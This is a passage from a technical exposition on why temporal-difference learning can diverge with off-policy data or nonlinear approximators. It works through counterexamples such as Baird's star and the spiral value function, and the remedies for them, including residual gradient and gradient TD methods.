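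With κ included, the on-policy proof shows that TD converges with any linearly independent features if γκ < 1. The largest ratio can therefore be up to 1.23 times the smallest at γ = 0.9, but only 1.02 times at γ = 0.99. These limits are conservative because they cover the worst possible features, and many learners with a larger mismatch will still converge.

### Enough parameters, but the wrong ones

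A positive definite symmetric part guarantees convergence, but convergence doesn't require it. The table with equal updates converges even though its matrix, the same D(I − γP), gives a negative quadratic form for errors of 1 and 2. From those errors, the sum of squares rises at first because the value of state 1 moves toward that of state 2, and then both errors fall to zero. The learner with a single parameter can't recover this way because its two errors always stay in the ratio 1 to 2.

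Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact condition for the expected update. They call TD *stable* if some step size makes it converge from every starting point. This happens if and only if:

- the equation Aw = b has a solution;
- every non-zero eigenvalue of A has a positive real part;
- any zero eigenvalue has a full set of eigenvectors, which rules out a steady drift.

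If A is invertible, we only need to check the eigenvalue condition. The updates then converge for step sizes between zero and the smallest value of 2 Re(λ)/|λ|² over the eigenvalues λ of A. For the three-state cycle, this upper limit is about 6.2. When the states valued w and 2w are updated equally often at γ = 0.9, A is −0.2, so the updates don't converge for any positive step size.

Off-policy updates can diverge even when the learner has as many parameters as states and can represent any values that a table can. Suppose we add a parameter u and value the states at w and 2w + u. The learner can now represent every pair of values, but an update to either state still changes the other's value through w. When both states are updated equally often and γ = 0.9, the eigenvalues of A are −0.075 ± 0.139i, so the estimates spiral outward.

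Wu and colleagues prove convergence when the feature vectors of different states are orthogonal, as they are in a table, so that an update to one state doesn't change the values of the others. The vectors here, (1, 0) and (2, 1), are linearly independent but not orthogonal. Wu and colleagues also correct earlier work that treated linearly independent features as enough to make an off-policy fixed point unique.

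A different extra parameter does prevent the divergence. Van Hasselt and colleagues value the states at w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), with u starting at zero, and find that the values grow at first and then return to zero. TD raises u while w is growing, which moves the ratio of the two values closer to 1. With both states updated equally often and γ = 0.9, w grows only if the value of state 2 is between 1.3 and 7.7 times that of state 1. Once u passes about 2.35, the ratio is below this range and w shrinks. Starting from w = 1 with small steps, the estimate for state 2 rises from 2 to more than 10 before falling.

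### From counterexample to proof

The first warnings came shortly before the w and 2w example. Bertsekas described a case in which the parameters converge to a poor estimate, even though the features allow a good one. In 1995 Baird published a star-shaped example in which the parameters diverge (discussed in a later section). The w and 2w example made it harder to attribute the failure to the features, because its features can represent the true values perfectly.

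Sutton then told Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that the divergence in their counterexample would disappear if the learner updated states as the chain visited them. In the acknowledgements of their 1997 paper, they credit this remark with prompting the work that led to their on-policy convergence proof.

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) reviews several methods developed to tolerate off-policy data. Gordon proposed restricting learners to *averagers*, approximators whose estimates are averages of the targets they were trained on. Averagers seem to require storing many of the training examples, which defeats the purpose of summarising them in a few parameters. *Least-squares TD* (LSTD) estimates A and b from the data and solves Aw = b directly. It has no sequence of updates that could diverge, but its computation per step grows with the square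 of the number of parameters.

### A fixed point can exist and be useless

LSTD avoids divergence by solving directly for the fixed point, but Kolter showed that with off-policy data the fixed point can be arbitrarily bad. The counterexample is a two-state chain that moves to either state with probability ½ at every step. The discount factor is 0.99 and the true values are 1 and 1.05. The learner has one parameter, w, and values the states at w and 1.051w, so w = 1 gives both values to within about 0.001.

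In the long run the chain spends half its time in each state. The table shows what happens to the fixed point as the share of updates given to state 1 increases.

| Share of updates to state 1 | A | Fixed point w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.998 |
| 0.700 | 0.0006 | 1.31 |
| 0.710 | 0.00007 | 3.68 |
| 0.711 | 0.00002 | 10.5 |
| 0.712 | −0.00003 | −5.3 |

The fixed point is b/A, and A passes through zero at a share of about 0.7114. If the feature were exact, b would reach zero at the same share, and the ratio would stay at 1. The error of 0.001 in the feature separates the two zeros slightly, so b is still positive when A is zero. The fixed point's error therefore grows without bound as the share approaches the value where A is zero.

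At a share of 0.711, A is still positive, so plain TD converges, but extremely slowly and to values more than ten times too large. At 0.712, TD diverges, and LSTD returns negative values for two states that are worth about 1. Proving that an off-policy method converges therefore doesn't show that its answer is good.

Kolter proposes reweighting the data. Under the new frequencies, averaging over next states and then projecting onto the features must never enlarge an estimate that the features can represent. When this condition holds, the error of the fixed point is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best fit. At γ = 0.99 this factor is at least 199, so the guarantee is weak, but without the condition no such bound is possible in general.

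Another approach is to penalise large parameters. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, add a penalty of strength η, which changes the fixed-point equation to (A + ηI)w = b. Their algorithm also uses a target network, and they prove an upper bound on the error of its solution, provided the features are not too large, though the error can still be large. In Kolter's example at a share of 0.711, a penalty of η = 0.001 would change the fixed point from 10.5 to 0.22.

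### Q-learning near its own greedy policy

Q-learning with linear features has all three parts of the triad, and for decades researchers widely believed that its weights could grow without bound. The examples behind that belief fix the sampling frequencies in advance, but a Q-learner usually chooses its actions from its current estimates, so its data change with its weights.

In 2024 Meyn proved that, with a suitable rule for choosing actions, the weights of linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability one. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that the expected squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level, and how quickly the influence of the starting weights fades. This result applies to the original algorithm, without a target network, replay buffer, penalty or cap on the weights.

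The rule for choosing actions is an *ε-softmax policy*. With a small probability ε the learner picks an action at random. Otherwise it favours actions with higher estimated values, with a probability proportional to

exp(κ_w Q(s, a))

The factor κ_w is a constant κ₀ when the length of the weight vector is at most 1, and κ₀ divided by that length when it is greater. Multiplying large weights by ten therefore leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The policy changes smoothly with the weights, even when they are very large.

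The theorem requires a sufficiently small ε and a sufficiently large κ₀, which keep the learner's behaviour close to the greedy policy that its targets evaluate, so the data are nearly on-policy. When the weights are large, the rewards hardly matter, and the updates pull the weights back for the same reason as in the on-policy case. In the w and 2w example, by contrast, the two states are sampled equally often however large w becomes.

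Liu and colleagues prove that the weights remain bounded but not that they converge to a point, so the weights may keep moving inside the bounded set. The size of that set depends on the discount factor, the rewards, the features and the numbers of states and actions. The theorem also doesn't show that the resulting policy is good.

The result also doesn't cover a learner that trains on a fixed log or explores very differently from its greedy policy. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes linear Q-learning as unstable in general and not fully understood. It discusses a provably stable variant that adds a target network and truncates the estimates.

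## The same cycle with a curved approximator: on-policy divergence

In the w and 2w example, updating the states as often as the chain visits them stopped the divergence. Here the data already come from the policy being evaluated, so that fix is unavailable. The chain is again the three-state cycle, with γ = 0.9, zero rewards and equally frequent updates to every state. TD converges on this chain with a table, but diverges with the nonlinear, one-parameter family of value functions that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used instead.

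### A spiral of value functions

Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, give constants for this family. Without a shift that they add for their own experiment, it is

V(w) = e^(0.01w) (a cos 0.866w − b sin 0.866w)

with a = (10, −7, −3) and b = (2.31, 7.51, −9.82). The three entries are the values of states 1, 2 and 3. (Agazzi and Lu print the last two entries of b in the opposite order. In that order a and b are not at right angles, and on this cycle the update would move inward.)

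If we plot each set of three values as a point in space, the correct answer is the origin. As w rises, the point spirals outward around the origin in the plane where the three values sum to zero, and each turn ends 7.5% further out than it began. As w falls, the point spirals inward and gets arbitrarily close to the origin, but it reaches the origin only in the limit w → −∞.

### Why the parameter keeps rising

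The table shows each state's contribution to the semi-gradient update at w = 0. The slope is the change in the state's value per unit of w, and the contribution, in the last column, is the TD error times the slope.

| State | Value | Target | TD error | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.35 | −8.65 | −1.90 | +16.4 |
| 2 | −7 | −4.50 | +2.50 | −6.57 | −16.4 |
| 3 | −3 | 3.15 | +6.15 | +8.47 | +52.1 |

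Each TD error would move its state's value toward zero or past it, and a table would make each change separately. With only one parameter, the learner has to raise or lower w for all three states together. The contributions of states 1 and 2 cancel, and state 3's contribution raises w. State 3 has a positive target because it leads to state 1, which is overvalued. The average contribution is +17.4, so w rises and the values move outward along the spiral.

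The same thing happens at every other w. On this plane, as in the table's inward spiral, the table's update has an inward part of 0.258 times the distance from zero and a sideways part of 0.130 times that distance. The learner can only move along the curve, so its update is the projection of the table's update onto the curve. The curve is almost a circle, which means that the inward part is almost perpendicular to it, and only about 1% of that part survives the projection. The sideways part survives almost whole. It points in the direction in which the spiral winds outward, so the net effect is

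dw/dt = 17.4 e^(0.02w)

This is positive for every w, so every expected update raises w, even with a smaller step size. The growth accelerates because larger values produce larger TD errors. In the limit of small steps, w goes from zero to infinity in 2.9 units of learning time, or about 1,440 updates at α = 0.002.

As in the w and 2w example, the expected update has a potential, here U(w) = −868 e^(0.02w), which keeps decreasing as w grows. The learner is descending a fixed surface, but the descent moves w away from the correct answer.

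Fitting each frozen target more thoroughly by gradient descent doesn't stop the divergence either. The nearest minimum of the frozen-target loss lies 59° further around the spiral and 1.2% further out, and the next target moves on by the same angle. The loss has a much lower minimum about eleven turns further in, where the values are less than half as large. A learner that searched the whole curve would find this minimum and converge, but gradient descent from the current parameters doesn't reach it.

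### What would stop it

The divergence needs both a sideways push and a curve that discards most of the inward pull. A steeper spiral would keep more of that pull, and if the 0.01 in the exponent were raised above 0.436, w would fall instead of rising. A spiral that steep grows at least about 24-fold per turn, so TD can diverge even when the windings aren't especially tight.

Making the chain reversible also removes the push. Brandfonbrener and Bruna kept the spiral and tried reverse transitions with probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.23. As the chain became more reversible, the learner eventually converged. If the reverse transitions take their probability from the forward ones, the push disappears at 0.25, where the chain is reversible. With the constants above, w starts to fall at a slightly lower probability, 0.244.

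Brandfonbrener and Bruna also tried longer targets on the same chain, and the learner converged with three-step targets. The spiral lies entirely in the plane of disagreements between states, where three-step targets remove the sideways push, as they did for the table.

| Steps before bootstrapping | dw/dt at w = 0 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +17.4 | Outward |
| 2 | +7.4 | Outward |
| 3 | −0.6 | Inward |
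| 4 | −2.2 | Inward |

All longer targets also lead inward. The learner remains slow because the curve still removes most of the inward pull. Starting from w = 0 with three-step targets, the learner takes about 260 units of learning time to halve its values, while a table takes about two.

Another approach is to change the algorithm. In *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues ran two methods on a version of the spiral. Both methods descend an explicit objective, and both reached the correct values while ordinary TD diverged. Wang, Zou and Zhou (2021) proved in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* that one of these methods approaches a stationary point of the objective at a rate of about 1/√T over T updates. The next section explains how such an objective is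 built.

### Not just one parameter, and not just this chain

Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that on-policy TD can also diverge when the approximator has more than one parameter. If the table's matrix D(I − γP) has at least one non-real eigenvalue, there is an approximator for which on-policy TD diverges from every starting point. To construct it, they find a plane in which errors rotate, wind a spiral inside it, and add ordinary parameters for the directions outside the plane. With n states, the approximator can change its values in n − 1 independent directions, one fewer than a table.

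Any general proof of convergence must therefore exclude these approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described their spiral as "somewhat contrived" and left open whether more standard approximators, such as neural networks, could diverge in the same way.

### Networks that can always shrink

A function is *homogeneous* of degree h if multiplying all its parameters by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^h. A neural network with no bias terms is homogeneous if it uses ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight.

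Such a network can always move its values straight toward zero by shrinking its weights, which a learner on the spiral can't do. The proof by Brandfonbrener and Bruna follows the length of the parameter vector. Let A stand for D(I − γP) and let V hold the current values. Homogeneity gives

½ d|w|²/dt = −h (VᵀAV − VᵀDR)

The convergence proof for linear TD showed that VᵀAV is at least (1 − γ)‖V‖². The reward term VᵀDR is at most ‖V‖‖R‖. The parameters must therefore shrink whenever ‖V‖ exceeds ‖R‖/(1 − γ), and the theorem follows:

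lim inf ‖V‖ ≤ ‖R‖ / (1 − γ)

However long learning continues, the values keep returning to a region of about this size. With zero rewards, as on the cycle, the parameter vector can never grow, so a network of this kind can't diverge as the spiral does.

The theorem allows the values to leave the region between visits. Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that they stay within a larger bounded region if small values always imply small parameters. Ordinary ReLU networks don't satisfy this condition, because setting the last layer to zero makes every value zero, however large the other weights are.

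The region is also large. If the cycle gives a reward of 1 for each step from state 1, the bound is 5.8, while the true values have a root-mean-square size of 3.4, so an estimate of zero everywhere would satisfy the theorem. Adding a linear part to the network improves the guarantee. The values then keep returning to within 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best linear fit, which is twice the factor in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original theorem for linear TD.

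### How much rotation an approximator can tolerate

Brandfonbrener and Bruna's other theorem guarantees convergence to the true values, but under stronger conditions. Let J(w) be the matrix of derivatives of the states' values with respect to the parameters. In small steps, the values follow

dV/dt = −J(w)J(w)ᵀ A (V − V*)

where V* holds the true values. The matrix JJᵀ is the *tangent kernel*. Its entry for two states measures how much an update to one changes the value of the other. For a table it is the identity, and the values follow the table's update exactly. Otherwise it stretches the update in some directions and shrinks it in others. Its *condition number*, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, measures how uneven this is.

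The environment has a number of its own. Let A_s and A_a be the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of A. The *reversibility coefficient* is

ρ = min over x of (‖A_s x‖² + ‖Ax‖²) / ‖A_a x‖²

ρ is infinite for a reversible chain, which has no antisymmetric part, and it falls as errors rotate more. By the theorem, the values converge to V* from any starting point if the condition number of the tangent kernel is below ρ at every w.

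The proof uses a Lyapunov function, eᵀA_s e, where e = V − V*. Its rate of change is

−‖JᵀAe‖² − ‖JᵀA_s e‖² + ‖JᵀA_a e‖²

Only the last term, which comes from the rotation, can make it rise. An uneven kernel might amplify this term and suppress the other two, but not by more than the kernel's condition number.

On the cycle ρ is 8.9, so an approximator may stretch some directions almost nine times as much as others and still converge. Two-step targets raise the limit to 80. The spiral exceeds both limits because its kernel has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which makes its condition number infinite. Any approximator with fewer parameters than states also has an infinite condition number, so the theorem can't cover a network that learns from screen images. An approximator outside the limit can still converge, as the spiral does with three-step targets.

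### Very wide networks that hardly move

A small enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight. In *lazy training*, the learner reaches its final values before its parameters move far enough for the curvature to matter. One way to do this is to start with outputs near zero and multiply them by a large constant c. The parameters then need to move only about 1/c as far to produce a given change in the values. The derivatives ∇V(s; w) barely change, so they act as fixed features, and nonlinear TD behaves like linear TD.

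Agazzi and Lu prove that on-policy TD converges exponentially fast under this scaling when c is large enough. If the network can adjust every state's value independently at the start, TD converges to the true values. Otherwise it converges to a nearby fixed point, with an error bound like the one for linear TD. In the first case, the sufficient value of c grows with 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about a hundred, other things being equal.

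They tested this on the spiral after shifting it so that the learner starts at zero and the true values lie at the centre. The learner diverged with c = 1. Lazy training with c = 100 removed the divergence, but the learner converged to a poor answer. With the constants above, the true values become −10, 7 and 3, and the linear approximation gives a fixed point near −1.1, −3.7 and 4.8. Its root-mean-square error is 8.1, which is worse than the 7.3 for the initial estimate of zero.

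Ordinary networks can do much better because they can move in more directions. Agazzi and Lu trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on longer versions of the cycle. The error fell exponentially toward zero with 100 hidden units and 30 states, but learning settled at a local fixed point with 10 units and 50 states. They also point out that a common way of choosing the initial weights already includes the scaling, with c equal to the square root of the number of hidden units, so a network with 10,000 hidden units starts with c = 100.

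Cai and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2019 for two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns. *Sampling Complexity of TD and PPO in RKHS* (2025) credits them with the first finite-sample analysis of neural TD. The approach extends to control. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and Gu that deep Q-learning finds the optimal policy if the network is wide enough.

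Width alone doesn't guarantee that TD converges, though. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) analyses infinitely wide networks that learn from a fixed data set. For these to converge, the tangent kernel among the states in the data, minus γ times the kernel between their next states and those states, must be positive definite. Off-policy data can violate this condition, as they did for the learner that valued its two states at w and 2w + u.

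### Networks that change their features

Brandfonbrener and Bruna object that lazy training leaves out feature selection. A network trained this way keeps the features it had at random initialisation and learns only how to combine them, whereas people use deep networks largely because they learn useful features. Agazzi and Lu accept that their guarantee comes with limited expressive power.

They also study the *mean-field* regime, in which the output is an average over very many hidden units and each unit can move a long way. Under technical conditions, if learning converges there, it converges to the true value function, but they could not prove that it converges. The lazy analysis does prove convergence, though the endpoint may be poor.

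In October 2026, Settai and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proof that semi-gradient TD converges in the mean-field regime while its features change. An earlier mean-field result had guaranteed only that the best estimate reached during training would be good. The new proof relies on the added noise and regularisation described earlier, and it assumes hidden units with bounded outputs, which excludes ReLU. The theorem rules out endless circling, but the kind of divergence seen on the spiral was already impossible in this setting, because an average of bounded outputs can't go to infinity.

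If the network can represent the true values, the error of the final estimate is at most

√(τD / (1 − γ))

where τ is the noise level and D measures how far the parameters that give the true values are from the distribution that the noise and penalty favour. With the same τ and D, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound about three times as large. A version of the theorem covers a form of Q-learning with off-policy data.

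*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) proves that a neural TD update, combined with a suitably constructed last layer, gives strictly better predictions than training the last layer alone on the same targets and data. This is a reason to let the features change during training. The paper's convergence result includes explicit error terms for sampling and finite network width.

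van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, allow approximators of any shape and any target period. Their theorem requires each update to contract the parameters by more than a change in the target can move them. For linear features they derive the constants in this condition from the data, but for nonlinear approximators they assume that it holds. The spiral can't satisfy it, because the condition implies that a fixed point exists, and on the spiral the expected update is positive at every finite w.

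## Baird's star: building an objective that can be descended

The diverging learners so far had very few parameters, but TD can also diverge when the learner has more weights than there are states. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) studied an environment where this happens and proposed giving value learning an objective and descending its true gradient.

### Seven states, eight weights

The star has six upper states and a seventh state that they all lead to. The learner estimates the value of upper state i as 2wᵢ + w₈ and the value of the seventh state as w₇ + 2w₈. In Sutton and Barto's textbook version, γ is 0.99 and every reward is zero. Setting all the weights to zero therefore gives the exact values, as does any multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, −2).

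The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state. The policy that generates the data does so one time in seven and otherwise moves to a random upper state, so it visits all seven states equally often. With the importance weighting described for the bakery's records, the expected update is the same as if every state had equal weight and always led to the seventh.

Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The estimated value is then 3 for each upper state and 12 for the seventh, so the target everywhere is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The TD error is 8.88 in each upper state and −0.12 in the seventh. The updates from all six upper states raise w₈, which counts double in the seventh state's value. With α = 0.01, the first expected update raises the upper predictions by 0.127 and their target by 0.150, so the gap widens. After 1,000 expected updates, the estimates are about 560 for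 the upper states and 680 for the seventh.

The growth has the same mechanism as in the w and 2w example, and a smaller step size only delays it. On-policy data would stop it, but in the long run they would contain only the seventh state.

### Differentiating the target too

Baird's *residual gradient* method keeps the term that TD drops. Let δ̄(s) be the Bellman error, the average TD error in state s under the policy being evaluated. The objective is the mean-square Bellman error

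BE(w) = Σ d(s) δ̄(s)²

and a step down its gradient is

w ← w + α δ̄(s) [∇V(s; w) − γ E ∇V(s′; w)]

where E averages over the next state. This is a fixed loss surface in the ordinary sense. According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), residual gradient methods converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with nonlinear approximators and off-policy data.

The method stops the divergence on the star. Within about 300 expected updates at α = 0.01, the upper states' values settle near 1.93 and the seventh state's near 1.95. Halving the remaining error then takes about 2.9 million updates, compared with about 49,000 for plain TD with a table.

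The shape of the objective's surface causes the delay. When all seven values are nearly equal, the upper states' errors almost vanish, and the seventh state's error is only 1% of its value. The root-mean-square Bellman error at this stage is 0.007, although every estimate is wrong by almost 2. Squaring the error turns a factor of 1 − γ into (1 − γ)², so the learner is in a long valley whose floor is almost level.

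### One next state is not enough

Residual gradient works from single transitions on the star because the next state is certain. The *double-sampling problem* arises when the next state is random, since the gradient is then a product of two averages over possible next states, and a single sampled next state can't give an unbiased estimate of that product.

In the bakery example, at the true values of £40 and £20, a regular customer who stays regular produces a TD error of 12 + 32 − 40 = 4, and one who lapses produces 12 + 16 − 40 = −12. Their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the average error is zero and the learner should leave the values unchanged on average. But if it uses the same next state for the error and for the gradient of the target, the target's part of the step changes the value of regular customers by −0.8 × 4 × 0.75 = −2.4 on average and the value of lapsed customers by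 +2.4. Transitions that start from a lapsed customer move both values in the same directions. The learner therefore moves away from the true values and toward the minimum of the squared TD error, at £34.30 and £25.70.

With two independent next states, one would supply the error and the other the gradient, and the push would average to zero. A simulator can provide the second sample by returning to the earlier state and running the step again, but ordinary experience provides only one. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* lists the need for a second sample and slow learning in practice as drawbacks of Baird's method.

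### The wrong values, and an error that data cannot reveal

Even with a perfect simulator, the objective itself has a problem. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with short episodes that start in A₁ or A₂ with equal probability. The learner can't distinguish these two states, so it treats them as a single state, A, with one value. Episodes from A₁ move to B and then end with a reward of 1, while episodes from A₂ move to C and then end with a reward of 0. With γ = 1, B has value 1, C has value 0, and the best shared value for A is ½.

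| | A | B | C | Squared error, first step | Squared error, second step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Minimum of the Bellman error | ½ | ¾ | ¼ | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

At the correct values, the move from A₁ to B looks like a gain of ½ and the move from A₂ to C like a loss of ½. The learner can halve the mean squared error by moving the values of B and C toward that of A, which spreads each gain or loss over two steps. Every transition here is deterministic, so a second sample of the next state would change nothing. TD instead finds the correct values.

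If we merge A₁ and A₂ into a single state that leads to B or C at random, the learner sees the same data as before. But the gain and the loss now belong to the same state, so its average TD error at the correct values is zero, and these values minimise the Bellman error. The Bellman error has a different minimum in each environment, so the learner cannot work out which minimum to look for, however much data it has.

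Sutton and Barto conclude that the Bellman error is *not learnable*. Their proof uses a different pair of environments that never terminate. In one, estimates of zero are exact. In the other, the same estimates have a mean-square Bellman error of 2/3. As γ approaches 1, minimizing this error in the second environment gives one state a value of −½, even though that state has its own weight and zero would be a sensible estimate.

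A learner can't observe the error in its values either, but it can still learn which weights minimize that error. The squared distance between its estimates and the observed returns differs from the value error only by a variance that doesn't depend on the weights, so the same weights minimize both. The Bellman error has no such substitute when the learner sees only features. A learner that could identify every state could estimate the Bellman error from enough data.

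### Measuring the error after projection

The alternative, the *projected Bellman error*, keeps only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. It replaces the list of errors δ̄ with the closest list that the features can produce, with distance weighted by the sampling frequencies, and takes the mean square of that new list. In the example with A₁ and A₂, projection averages the errors of +½ and −½ to zero, so the correct values minimise the projected error. Hanna points out in a University of Wisconsin lecture that the data distribution uniquely determines the projected error, which makes it learnable.

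With linear features, the projected error has a simple form. Let g be the expected TD update and φ′ the features of the next state. Then

PBE(w) = gᵀ C⁻¹ g, with g = b − Aw = E[δφ] and C = E[φφᵀ]

The objective is the squared length of the TD update, measured in a metric defined by C. It is zero exactly at the TD fixed point, where TD would stop. The TD update is generally not the gradient of any function, but its squared length is a function of the weights, so a learner can descend it.

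The first *gradient TD* method, GTD, uses the plain squared length |g|². Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei published it in 2008. Half the downhill gradient is

−½ ∇|g|² = Aᵀ(b − Aw)

TD's expected update is b − Aw, and GTD multiplies this by Aᵀ. The resulting update matrix, AᵀA, is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, whatever the sampling frequencies are. If A is invertible, repeating the expected update with small enough steps brings the weights to the TD fixed point. In the w and 2w example, with γ = 0.9 and equal updates, A is −0.2. Multiplying the TD update of +0.2w by A gives −0.04w, which moves w toward zero.

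### Why a second weight vector is needed

GTD's gradient is again a product of two averages. Aᵀ is the average of (φ − γφ′)φᵀ, and b − Aw is the average of δφ. Estimating both from the same transition brings back the double-sampling problem.

Gradient TD methods avoid it by remembering one of the averages. A second vector z, with its own step size β, keeps a running estimate built from many past transitions. Each new transition then has to supply only the other factor. (The updates below omit the importance weights that off-policy data require.)

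| Method | Update to z | Update to w |
|---|---|---|
| GTD | z ← z + β(δφ − z) | w ← w + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀz) |
| GTD2 | z ← z + β(δ − φᵀz)φ | w ← w + α(φ − γφ′)(φᵀz) |
| TDC | z ← z + β(δ − φᵀz)φ | w ← w + α[δφ − γφ′(φᵀz)] |

In GTD, z estimates E[δφ]. GTD2 and TDC, which followed in 2009, descend the projected Bellman error, whose gradient contains C⁻¹E[δφ]. That vector solves a linear regression that predicts the TD error from the features, and each update to z is one step of this regression. The product φᵀz therefore predicts the TD error in the current state.

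TDC (TD with gradient correction) adds a correction to the plain TD update. The correction is the term that TD drops, with the predicted TD error in place of the observed one. At the bakery's true values, the predicted error is zero, so the correction is also zero and the learner stays there, whereas the observed errors of 4 and −12 moved it away from those values.

### Fast and slow variables

z has to estimate an average that changes whenever w changes. Vivek Borkar's 1997 work on *two-timescale stochastic approximation* gives conditions under which such a pair of updates converges. Write them as

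z ← z + βₖ [F(w, z) + noise]
w ← w + αₖ [G(w, z) + noise]

where k counts updates. Suppose βₖ is much larger than αₖ. While z makes a substantial move, w hardly changes, so z settles near the point z*(w) that it would reach if w were fixed. By the time w has moved noticeably, z has settled again. The slow variable therefore behaves as if z were always at its resting point, and in the limit it follows

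dw/dt = G(w, z*(w))

This equation has no noise and no z in it. In gradient TD, it is gradient descent on the chosen objective.

The step sizes must satisfy

Σ αₖ = Σ βₖ = ∞, Σ (αₖ² + βₖ²) < ∞, αₖ/βₖ → 0

The infinite sums let both variables move as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares makes the noise average out, and the last condition separates the timescales. For example, αₖ = 1/k and βₖ = 1/k^(2/3) meet all the conditions. Their ratio αₖ/βₖ is 0.1 after a thousand updates and 0.01 after a million.

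The theorem also requires that the variables stay bounded, that z have a single stable resting point for each w, that this point vary continuously with w, and that the slow equation settle at a single point. Both variables then converge with probability one.

The w and 2w example shows the two stages. At w = 10, the TD errors in the two states are 8 and −2. The weight that best predicts these errors from the features 1 and 2 is z = 0.8, and in general it is z*(w) = 0.08w. Once z reaches this value, both GTD2 and TDC change w at the rate −0.016w.

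TDC fails to converge if z changes too slowly. Its expected update to w is 0.2w − 2.7z, which is almost the plain TD update while z is near zero. With constant small step sizes, TDC converges on this example only if β exceeds 0.08α. GTD2 has no plain TD term and converges at any ratio of β to α, though a slow z delays it.

For nonlinear approximators, Maei and colleagues project onto the tangent plane, the set of value functions the approximator could reach if its outputs kept changing with the weights at their current rates. The plane turns as the weights change, which adds a second-derivative term to the update. Wang and colleagues obtained their 1/√T rate for this version by bounding the *tracking error*, the distance between z and z*(w), in terms of the gradient of the objective. Their guarantee is for convergence to a stationary point, which may not be a global minimum.

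### What the guarantee costs

Gradient TD removes the divergence from every linear example in the earlier sections where A is invertible, but it often learns slowly because multiplying by Aᵀ squares small rates. On the three-state cycle, TD reduces an error shared by all the states at a rate of 0.033, and GTD reduces it at 0.0011. In the w and 2w example, A is zero at γ = 5/6, so the projected error is zero for every w and has no slope to descend.

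On Baird's star, projection makes no difference, because eight weights can represent any seven values. With z settled, GTD2 and TDC follow the same path as residual gradient and also need 2.9 million updates to halve the last error. The projected Bellman error would fall almost to zero early on, while the values stayed near 2.

Convergence also leads only to the TD fixed point, which can be arbitrarily bad with off-policy data, as in Kolter's two-state example.

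The methods also have two step sizes to tune, and the best ratio depends on the problem. One response is *TDRC*, which adds a penalty of strength η on the size of z. A larger penalty shrinks the correction and makes the method more like TD. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that earlier studies found TDC better than GTD2, and TDRC with η fixed at 1 better than TDC across several problems.

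The penalty can greatly speed up convergence or make learning diverge again. On the star with z settled, η = 1 makes the slowest error shrink about 36 times as fast as under TDC. In the w and 2w example at γ = 0.9, any η above 0.2 brings the divergence back, because the weakened correction no longer outweighs the TD term.

### A single weight vector with a delay

Qian and Zhang (2023), in *Revisiting a Design Choice in Gradient Temporal Difference Learning*, remove the second vector and its step size. They return to keeping a running estimate of the whole matrix Aᵀ, an idea that the inventors of GTD had considered and rejected. The estimate takes memory and computation proportional to the square of the number of features.

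Their version estimates Aᵀ from a single transition, taken some steps after the one that supplies the TD error:

w ← w + α (φ₊ − γφ′₊)(φ₊ᵀφ) δ

Here φ₊ and φ′₊ are the features at the start and end of the later transition. The two transitions come from the same run and are still correlated, but the correlation fades as the gap between them grows. With a constant gap, some correlation would remain, and the average update matrix might not be positive definite. Qian and Zhang let the gap grow as the square of the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps it is 190. They estimate that an agent that had taken three billion steps a second since the beginning of the universe would need a gap of about 4,000.

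They prove that the weights converge to the TD fixed point with probability one. For a variant that keeps the weights inside a fixed ball, the expected squared error falls about as fast as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for on-policy TD. But AᵀA still governs the average update, so the flat directions remain flat and the constants in the rate can be large.

Qian and Zhang describe their experiments as preliminary. They tried 21 step sizes for each method and averaged the results over ten runs. On Boyan's chain, an on-policy test problem, the method ended with a lower projected Bellman error than GTD2 and TDC. On Baird's star, it matched GTD2, TDC and TDRC, while plain TD diverged. The theorem doesn't cover the star, because it requires linearly independent features and the star has eight features for only seven states. The results on the star are also measured by projected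 Bellman error, which can be tiny there even when the values are wrong.

### Gradient TD with deep networks

The second derivatives in the nonlinear version of TDC are awkward for a large network. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) introduced an objective that avoids them. It uses the identity

x² = max over h of (2xh − h²)

whose maximum is at h = x. Applying this to the Bellman error in each state gives

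max over h of Σ d(s) [2 δ̄(s) h(s) − h(s)²]

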